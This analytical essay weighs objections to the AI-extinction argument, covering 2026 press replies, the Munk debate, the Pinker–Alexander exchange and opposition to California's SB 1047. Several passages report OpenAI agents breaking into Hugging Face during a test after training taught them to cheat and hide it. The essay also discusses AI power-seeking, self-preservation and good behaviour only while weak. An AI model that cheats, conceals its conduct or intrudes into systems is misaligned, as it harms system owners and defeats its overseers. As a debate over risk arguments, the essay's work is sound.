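This is good evidence against the claim about readers. But *Nature*'s editors and Myers West were talking about governments, investors and the people whom officials consult, and a survey using five headlines can't test claims about those groups. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give every one a nine, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. The first two studies also collected rankings, which come closer to a trade-off, but the published test relies on the ratings. Finally, a single sitting doesn't show the effect of reading such headlines for a year.

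The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which seems about right. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it says that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

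There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald (2023), *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, which found that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field continued to receive funding. These trends are evidence against a collapse of interest, but they can't show how much more attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

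### The replies of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Critics now had an actual incident to discuss as well as predictions. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

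The British magazine Prospect ran a reply that sets probabilities aside and says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing". Much of it could have been written in 2023: the industry sets the terms of debate, the media treat its staff as the only experts, and existential risk distracts from the technology already in use. But it also attacks the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at any cognitive task. According to the essay, AGI's proponents leave out empathy and emotional intelligence, and what remains is an arbitrary collection of abilities that are technically achievable and commercially useful. This objection to P1 does not apply to Carlsmith's version, for which an arbitrary collection is enough if it includes the tasks that confer power.

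The news site Zeteo published an essay in which Soares argued that the threat was real, and a reply by the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx. Marx compares the danger to the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster and raises a motive objection, asking why anyone should trust the industry's warnings. That objection is harder to sustain against someone who has resigned than against the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement. The newsletter Big Technology also argues against it, saying the warnings would make terrible marketing because they had prompted calls for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the newsletter adds that whistleblowers may gain book deals and podcast appearances, and it makes an evidence objection of its own, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable".

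The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) revived the frailty argument, using the summer's hacking as evidence. The columnist writes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before the Hugging Face attack, and that other incidents apparently happened because people left systems running unattended, and concludes that humans can control AI if they bother to. As an objection to P4, this backfires, because one way oversight can fail is that engineers disable the safeguards and stop watching.

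The same column quotes another evidence objection, from Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. He calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The columnist also wonders why Anthropic had reportedly warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its draft share prospectus, and suggests prudence, "doom-bragging" about the product's power, or a wish to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

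The essay in Breakthrough Journal engages most with the premises. Its two writers mostly work on environmental controversies and claim no expertise in AI. They call the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks its instructions. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but in the sense that P2 requires, the first case is usually misuse and only the second is misalignment. The writers also ask whose intentions should count, given that armies want AI that kills. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to align AI with humanity as a whole, but it gives no reason to think AI will do what its makers want.

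Their evidence against P2 is better. They see no clear sign of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and say that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. But they explain the Hugging Face attack much as proponents of P2 would. They say training rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and cover it up, and then did so in a new setting. They deny that the agents acted of their own volition, but P2 doesn't require that. They also doubt part of P5, because a nuclear war could kill billions without killing everyone. They think that would be bad enough, and would rather judge AI safety by catastrophes short of extinction.

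These few prominent essays are not a representative sample of the press, so any comparison with 2023 is tentative. Objections about priorities and motives appear in both sets. Objections about evidence are more prominent in 2026, probably because Hubinger had given a number that critics could dispute. The objections to the premises have also changed. In 2023 Andreessen argued from what AI is, and Schneier from how he expected it to develop. By 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* columnist and the Breakthrough writers were arguing about why particular systems had broken into particular computers, which outsiders can investigate.

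## Public debates, book reviews and open letters

An essayist who denies that AI will kill everyone can attack one of the argument's five premises and ignore the rest, but in a debate an opponent can bring up a premise he skipped. This happened to Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, in the October 2026 podcast *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman expected that smaller disasters would come first and give people a chance to prevent worse ones. The host, Shapira, replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies holding a "big red button".

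Korman answered this challenge to P4 by suggesting that another company might warn OpenAI, and that Donald Trump could order a drone strike if OpenAI could no longer stop its system. Such a warning has a precedent. In July, OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. But the episode also shows that a developer can miss what its own agents are doing, and a drone strike works only while the system is in a building that someone can find.

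### The Munk Debate

The best-known debate on the subject took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. The resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Melanie Mitchell argued against it with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

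A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had quoted LeCun calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". On stage, he had to give reasons for this view. The table sorts the main claims by premise.

| | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun and Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The brain is a machine, and nothing prevents engineers from building a better one | Today's systems lack understanding and can't plan, so human-level AI is not close |
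| P2 | Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI has the goals its makers wanted | LeCun: engineers will build in objectives and guardrails. Mitchell: a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant |
| P3 | An AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself | LeCun: the wish to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence |
| P4 | One careless or malicious developer could be enough | LeCun: AI will become safe gradually, as jet engines did, and good AI will beat bad AI |
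| P5 | Humans have wiped out less capable species | Mitchell: society is resilient, and past fears of technology were overblown |

LeCun's answer on P2 is the most constructive in the right-hand column, because he describes a way to build AI that would do what its makers intend. But even if his design works, the resolution could still be true if somebody else built an unsafe system, which is why Bengio's point about a single careless developer matters. LeCun needed his claim about good AI beating bad AI to answer that point. The claim assumes that the good AI is itself under control and that defending is no harder than attacking. The second assumption looks weak for biological weapons, since a virus can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine.

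The jet-engine comparison works only if people survive early failures and can learn from them. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. If AI's failures start small, as Schneier expects, developers can learn in the same way. Proponents of P4 fear that the first failure of a sufficiently capable system would leave nobody to learn from it.

People have often wrongly predicted ruin from new technology, so Mitchell's appeal to past fears is a reason to lower the estimate of AI risk, though it isn't an objection to any particular premise. These failed predictions are weaker evidence against extinction than against lesser disasters, because nobody would be around to record an extinction forecast that came true.

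The two sides also disagreed about what the resolution meant, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% could agree with both. Tegmark and Bengio took it to mean that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore, and thought a few percent was enough. Mitchell treated it as a prediction that needed evidence, and called such predictions speculation.

At the start, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions by the end, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the opponents' gain at 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes wins, although almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

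A shift this small is poor evidence about anyone's arguments. If it is a net figure, many more people could have changed sides in both directions. The audience also voted only on the conclusion, so a listener who stopped believing P1 after hearing Mitchell would have cast the same vote as one who stopped believing P4 after hearing LeCun.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, tired of Steven Pinker's social media posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had once won a Munk Debate on whether humankind's best days lie ahead, but six days later he declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". In his view they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward put-downs, and the choice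 of audience tilts the vote. He also thought that people should bet on predictions someone can verify, not on an audience's mood.

The Toronto vote gives some support to Pinker's view that live debates are bad for finding the truth. Alexander agreed with that view in an open letter of his own, but said he had wanted a debate anyway so that he could read Pinker's words aloud to him and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Alexander was joking, but he described well the kind of questioning Pinker avoided. A writer can skip an awkward question in a letter, and only readers who remember the question will notice.

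Pinker had been a critic for years. In March 2023, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The complaint has some merit, because doubts about each premise compound, but it works only if the critic can say which steps are weak, and how weak. His 2026 letter is easier to answer because it lists specific arguments.

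**Intelligence is not a single quantity.** Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This argument, which Alexander quotes in full before replying, is an objection to P1.

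Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g*, and Alexander cites similar findings in rats and primates. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof that claimed to prove that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. Nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a person or a snake, even though a snake is longer than a person but not taller.

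The spoof is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning, because the phrase can be clear for extreme comparisons even if it is vague for close ones. The 80% figure is less decisive. The models in such studies differ greatly in size and training data, and a model with more of both tends to do better at everything. That explains why the scores are correlated, but it doesn't show how far they can rise. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. His better point is that nobody has given a compelling reason why it should level off just below human ability.

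The evidence about correlated abilities doesn't address the other half of Pinker's argument, that even a very clever machine would have to run experiments. Cells take days to grow however fast the experimenter thinks. Waiting for results could slow an intelligence explosion and give people more time to react. But it doesn't refute P1 in Carlsmith's version, which only requires AI to outdo the best humans, because human scientists have to wait for the same cells.

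The writer Richard Hanania, who had discussed the question with Pinker by email, suggests that people accept Alexander's picture so easily because bad objections to *g* may have led its defenders to imagine a linear scale covering all species and machines. Even if he is right, this does not show whether the picture is accurate.

A Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, reports that Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. LeCun had said much the same in Toronto. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that clever machines will naturally want power, but P3 doesn't depend on that assumption. As Singal notes, people who fear AI have long argued that it wouldn't need malice to kill us. To refute P3, Pinker would have to explain why an AI with ambitious goals would not seek the means to achieve them.

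The usual example of P3 is an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker calls it preposterous, and IT之家 adds that it assumes a system madly devoted to one goal. The criticism is fair, since a chatbot trained on human writing has many dispositions and some of them restrain others. Whether that makes AI safe depends on what the dispositions are. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people. A machine with several goals would be no safer than one with a single goal if none of them included concern for people.

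In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had also argued that the story contradicts itself, because a machine smart enough to conquer the world would be too smart to misunderstand an order so badly. Mitchell's remark about superintelligence relies on the same reasoning. But understanding an order doesn't create a motive to follow it. Similarly, people can know that their taste for sweetness evolved to steer them towards energy and still buy sucralose, which provides almost none.

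**Safety engineering.** According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. So he accepts at least part of the misuse route. His optimism on P4 depends on developers actually doing this engineering, yet he admits he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of those driving the race belong to the community that had warned about it, but the fact that even worried people join the race makes P4 more plausible.

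### Pinker's record as a forecaster

In part of his reply, Alexander reviews Pinker's past predictions. He writes that Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both took part in a dispute over GPT-3, which failed at problems such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and someone adds a third. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

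GPT-4 could count the trophies. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to IT之家, Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

His record counts a good deal against him on P1. If someone's theory of intelligence led him to expect larger models to keep failing, and they stopped failing, the theory needs revising. The 2023 remark is harder to judge, because progress can look exponential on one measure and steady on another. His record is weak evidence about P2 or P3, because a person can be badly wrong about how clever AI will become and still be right that clever AI won't seek power.

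### Pinker's second reply

The exchange didn't end there. On 23 November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject at much greater length, under an opening heading that throws Alexander's "Really? Really?" back at him. He begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. (Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast, has debated Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast such change could come.)

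The story sounds far-fetched when Pinker quotes it, and the chance of exactly those events must be tiny, as it is for any detailed story about the future, including cheerful ones. The catastrophe argument doesn't require drones or chemical sprays, so ridicule of those details should sway a reader only slightly. Pinker also points out that 2027 was only six weeks away and that the forecasters had called it the most likely year. But the scenario he quotes puts the killing in 2030, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027.

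Pinker's attack on the probabilities is more serious. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five and elsewhere at one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Alexander can't derive his number from a record of past extinctions, and the gap between a fifth and a third shows how imprecise it is. But this is an objection about evidence, and an imprecise number may still be roughly right. If Alexander's lower figure were ten times too high, the risk would be 2%, far more than the one in ten million that Price treats as a crude ceiling. Pinker also has an implicit estimate, because calling a scenario preposterous means giving it a very low probability.

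Robbins, writing as the novelist Ayn Rand, thinks Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, and disagree only about what kind of thing it is. She asks Alexander what the machine is supposed to be smarter *at*. Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power is a reasonable answer. The two men also agree less about policy than she suggests, since Alexander favours an international deal to slow AI down, according to IT之家, and Pinker's remedy is better engineering.

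Still, neither man was trying to pass or defeat a particular bill, and they mostly disputed whether P1 to P4 are true. That fits the prediction that authors address the premises when their rewards depend on rigour. Both men have reputations as careful reasoners to protect, and thousands of readers who would notice a bad argument.

### Critics with a stake in the outcome

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a more direct interest. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training AI to do people's jobs, so a halt to AI development would probably ruin it. Their November 2025 essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay's strongest argument is against P2.

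Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI strange, inhuman drives, and they cite cases of chatbots behaving badly as evidence. The Mechanize founders reply that humans behave badly in the same ways. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, it was repeating something people have said. If AI learns its motives from human writing, it may end up with motives like ours, and most people don't want to exterminate everyone. The founders add that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept a superintelligent human should accept a superintelligent machine with a similar character.

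The best reply is that an AI's goals can be entirely human and still not be the ones its makers intended, which is all P2 requires. xAI, for example, did not intend to build an AI that admired Hitler. The history of dictators also suggests that human motives are a poor guarantee of safety in something far more powerful than any human. The objection is stronger against the extinction half of P5, because an AI with recognisably human motives might seize power and still want people around, whereas one with alien motives might have no use for them.

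They also call the book's theory unfalsifiable, because its decisive predictions concern superintelligent systems that don't exist yet. This is a persuasive objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but it doesn't make the theory false. A system that behaves well only while it is too weak to win would still look safe in tests done while it is weak, so optimists should be less confident too.

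Neil Chilson reviewed the same book for Reason, a libertarian magazine. He works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, so he too has a stake in what governments do. His review makes a strong policy objection. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, if necessary by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", and they accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. They also claim that their measures wouldn't much affect most people's daily lives or the power of the state, but a treaty that authorises bombing looks like a considerable increase in state power.

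Their reply is that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can. Whether that is enough depends on the premises, as a rough calculation shows. Let $r$ be the amount by which the treaty lowers the chance of extinction, $w$ the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and $h$ how bad such a war would be as a fraction of extinction. Leaving aside its other costs and benefits, the treaty is worth having only if

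$$r > w \times h$$

Suppose that the treaty would halve the risk from AI and that a nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should then accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk of war, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should accept at most 0.1 points. The two would judge the same airstrikes differently even if they agreed about war. A critic therefore has to go back to P1 to P5 to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, but may not need to do so to persuade a senator.

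Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, subtitled his essay *2023* "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer", but he is not sceptical about AI's abilities. He recalls that GPT-2 failed at simple classification tasks in policy research and that by 2023 such tasks had become trivial for language models. Unlike Pinker, he concluded that real artificial intelligence might be on the horizon. A critic who grants that much of P1 has to dispute a later step in the argument.

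Ball says that the ideas he formed in 2023 played a major role in his recent decision to oppose some of the American government's actions against the AI industry, and that those actions confirmed many of his early fears. The policy fight evidently helped persuade him to set down views he already held as compactly as he could.

His alarm about the government is a serious reason against any remedy that gives officials more control over AI, since they may abuse it. But it also lends some support to the catastrophe argument by making P4 more plausible. Most people would not trust a government to stop a dangerous machine if that government misuses its power over AI companies.

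## What opponents of California's SB 1047 said about the risk

Opponents of SB 1047 wrote to persuade California's legislators to vote the bill down or, failing that, Governor Newsom to veto it, whereas Pinker and the founders of Mechanize wrote for general readers. The opponents' letters show which arguments people choose when a decision is weeks away.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put duties on companies that train very large models. It covered any model that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million.

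SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to guard it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required outside auditors to check compliance every year from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

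If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill also included whistleblower protections, a Board of Frontier Models, and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

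Most of these duties depended on the definition of "critical harm". It meant any of four harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative":

- the "creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" that leads to mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with the model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them
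- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

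The weapons clause and the part of the cyberattack clause about instructions describe the misuse route. The clause on limited oversight instead concerns a model acting on its own, which relates to P2 and P4, but $500 million of damage falls far short of P5. The definition doesn't require AI that outperforms people at most strategic tasks, and it doesn't mention extinction.

Even a legislator certain that superintelligence is impossible would have had to decide what to do about bioweapons, so opponents had little reason to rebut most of P1 to P5. The objections to the premises that mattered were that a model gives an attacker little real help, that the attacker couldn't get the materials or make them work, and that safeguards and defences would stop the attack.

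### Objections to the bill's design

Opponents' most persistent complaint was that SB 1047 made developers responsible for other people's crimes. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March that the bill regulated developers instead of "problematic users". In May, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) published a letter in which ten trade associations argued that liability should rest with whoever intended the harm. In late August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) put on its website, compared the bill to requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car.

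The comparison is exaggerated, because by then the bill required reasonable care from developers, not a guarantee. Punishing users also does little to prevent the worst cases, since someone willing to start a pandemic is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit.

The objection is stronger for open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. The AI Alliance, in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, pointed out that a developer cannot switch off a model that somebody else has downloaded. In a letter to Senator Wiener dated 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) raised the same fear in an op-ed for Fortune. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*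 summarises her argument that no developer can foresee every misuse and that a compulsory kill switch would make developers hesitant to contribute. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her saying that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research".

These complaints had some effect. In the final text, the shutdown duty applies only to models "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm known as a16z, had objected on 2 August that the bill lacked this limit for original models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the limit and the $10 million fine-tuning threshold as signs that Wiener had listened to open-source developers. Legislators also dropped the penalty of perjury for developers' safety certifications, which a16z had criticized too. Because a policy objection can win an amendment even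 if the bill passes, it is more useful than it would be if the only outcome were a yes-or-no vote.

Opponents made two contrasting complaints about the bill's size thresholds. The trade associations wrote that size is a poor guide to danger, so the bill missed small, malicious models. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon catch too many companies. It said that at least three existing models already exceeded $3\times10^{25}$ operations, but it was comparing the total computing power behind models such as Llama 3.1 with the bill's threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for models trained from scratch was $10^{26}$. The firm had better evidence in the growth of training runs. If they grow 4.1-fold each year, as its letter reports, a developer now using $3\times10^{25}$ operations will reach $10^{26}$ in about ten months.

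Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it cited how much start-ups had raised from investors, but a company that has raised $100 million hasn't necessarily spent that much on one model.

Others objected to a state regulating these risks. OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal agencies should manage weapons risks because they have the expertise. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) feared a patchwork of state rules and told legislators that more than 850 Californian AI start-ups had raised $31 billion that year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work.

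In a letter opposing the bill, Andreessen Horowitz argued that it was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states. The firm also wrote in the letter that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. The second claim weakens the first, because if leaving were that easy, the bill would burden the rest of the country less.

### How many disputed the danger

The table covers twelve prominent texts from 2024. They include a second letter from Lofgren, sent jointly with Eshoo to the Speaker of the California Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024), and a joint letter from eight organisations, published by NetChoice (2024). The date of the joint letter comes from the R Street Institute's copy, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). These are well-known opponents picked by hand, so the proportions may not hold for everyone who opposed the bill.

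| Date | Author | Main objections | Claim about the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Chamber of Progress | Regulates developers instead of users; impossible certification; favours existing models | Nightmare scenarios have "no basis in reality"; no reason given |
| 8 May | SIIA (ten associations) | Vague duties; liability; conflict with federal rules | None; accepts "very real risks" from small, malicious models |
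| Undated, on an earlier version | AI Alliance | Shutdown duty and liability would end open release of large models | Open models are more secure because outsiders can find flaws (borderline) |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Unconstitutional; vague; burdens start-ups; existing law is enough | None |
| 6 August | NVCA | Lost jobs and tax revenue; impractical standards; harsh penalties | None |
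| 6 August | Li | Liability for misuse; kill switch; damage to academic research; neglect of existing problems | None in the arguments that heise online and Reason report |
| 7 August | House Science Committee Democrats (Lofgren) | Immature testing science; damage to open source; neglect of present harms | "Little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Federal matter; damage to open source; little effect on attackers | **Yes:** controls on physical materials; "debunked" claims about AI abilities |
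| 21 August | OpenAI | Federal matter; threat to American and Californian leadership | None |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Premature; duplicates federal work; deters small businesses | None |
| Late August | California Chamber of Commerce (on CCIA's site) | Liability; customer checks; size thresholds | Weapons risks are "speculative"; no reason given |
| 27 August | NetChoice and R Street Institute (joint letter) | Regulates development instead of misuse; compliance costs; uncertainty | **Yes:** language models "pose no existential threat" |

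All twelve object to the policy, and two also dispute a premise of the risk argument. The AI Alliance's point that finding flaws might help defenders would count as a third only on a generous reading. The Alliance used it to argue for exemptions, and repairing a flaw in a published model does not fix the copies attackers have already downloaded.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that the country already had "robust controls in place for many of the physical threats", a remark about materials that bears directly on the misuse route. A strong brief against the bill would have developed this argument, but they gave it one sentence and didn't name the controls. In the same paragraph they called for more federal rules on physical tools, which suggests that they thought the existing ones were incomplete.

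Chamber of Progress denied the danger more bluntly, treating "machines run amok" as pure fantasy, but gave legislators no reason to agree. Two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, which gave the phrase some basis in reality, although nobody died.

In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren raised two other kinds of objection, one about priorities and one about evidence. She thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. She also cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too thin to show how much danger open models add beyond that of older technology.

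The joint letter calls the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The lack of past cases is weak evidence about future models, since even GPT-4 had been public for less than eighteen months.

A legislator can't judge the bill from the objection alone that the danger is unproven. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bill would cost companies $200 million a year and that a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. Leaving other effects aside, the bill would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. Opponents who show that attackers can't get the materials give a legislator a way to judge whether the bill could do that.

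In June 2023, Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea of murderous AI as a category error. In August 2024, the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a fourteen-page letter about liability, vagueness and the Constitution that did not repeat this argument. The change fits the incentive model's prediction that authors switch to policy objections when they want to sway a decision. But the letter was signed by a lawyer and answered one in which Wiener had made legal claims, which could also explain its focus on law.

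### What the cited studies found

The joint letter quotes "the latest independent academic research" as concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Its footnote leads to ScienceDaily, a website that republishes university press releases. The quoted sentence is ScienceDaily's summary of a release about work at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt.

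The study is *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024). Emergent abilities are skills that small models lack and large ones seem to acquire suddenly, without being trained for them. In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The researchers suspected that many apparent new abilities were actually in-context learning. Training a chatbot to follow instructions might teach it to use an instruction much as it would use examples.

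The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, with models of up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. They compared models with and without instruction training, and prompts with and without examples. When they removed in-context learning, the supposed emergent abilities mostly disappeared. They concluded that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language explain what the models can do.

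This result is useful for understanding how the models work, but concluding "no existential threat" from it requires two more assumptions, both doubtful. The first is that explaining how a model does something shows the limits of what it can do. A model that solves a problem through in-context learning has still solved it, and the experiments don't show how hard a problem such a model could eventually solve. The second is that a finding about models up to GPT-3's size applies to all later models, including those trained in other ways.

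Even if both steps were sound, the conclusion would not apply to most of SB 1047. An attacker can give a model instructions and examples, and Lu and colleagues found that models do well under those conditions, so misuse doesn't require a model that secretly teaches itself chemistry.

The researchers' own comments were mixed. In the press release, Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, which supports the letter's argument. The joint letter left out the caveat from his colleague Iryna Gurevych that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

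The reassurance was soon out of date. On 12 September 2024, between the joint letter and the veto, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reason through a problem before answering. In its own safety report, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. By 2026, according to Scott Alexander, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody could have put a worked example of that in the prompt. Lu and colleagues may still be right about the models they tested, but the claim that models "cannot acquire new skills" is no longer a good reason to expect later ones to be harmless.

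Lofgren and Eshoo cite two studies to support their claim that AI safety researchers disagree about "scope, taxonomies, and definitions". They describe one, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), as a rigorous statistical analysis that debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Those phrases come from separate papers. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* was Microsoft researchers' account of GPT-4, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues were answering earlier claims about emergent abilities.

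Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argues that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model gets each step of an answer right with probability $p$, and that the answer has $L$ steps. If one mistake spoils everything and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is

$$\Pr(\text{all correct}) = p^L$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of getting a twenty-step answer entirely right is about 1% when $p$ is 80%, 36% when $p$ is 95%, and 82% when $p$ is 99%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score for complete answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in arithmetic by GPT-3 models, and the jumps largely disappeared when they rescored the answers with measures that gave partial credit. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests,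 more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give little or no credit for near misses. The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable measure.

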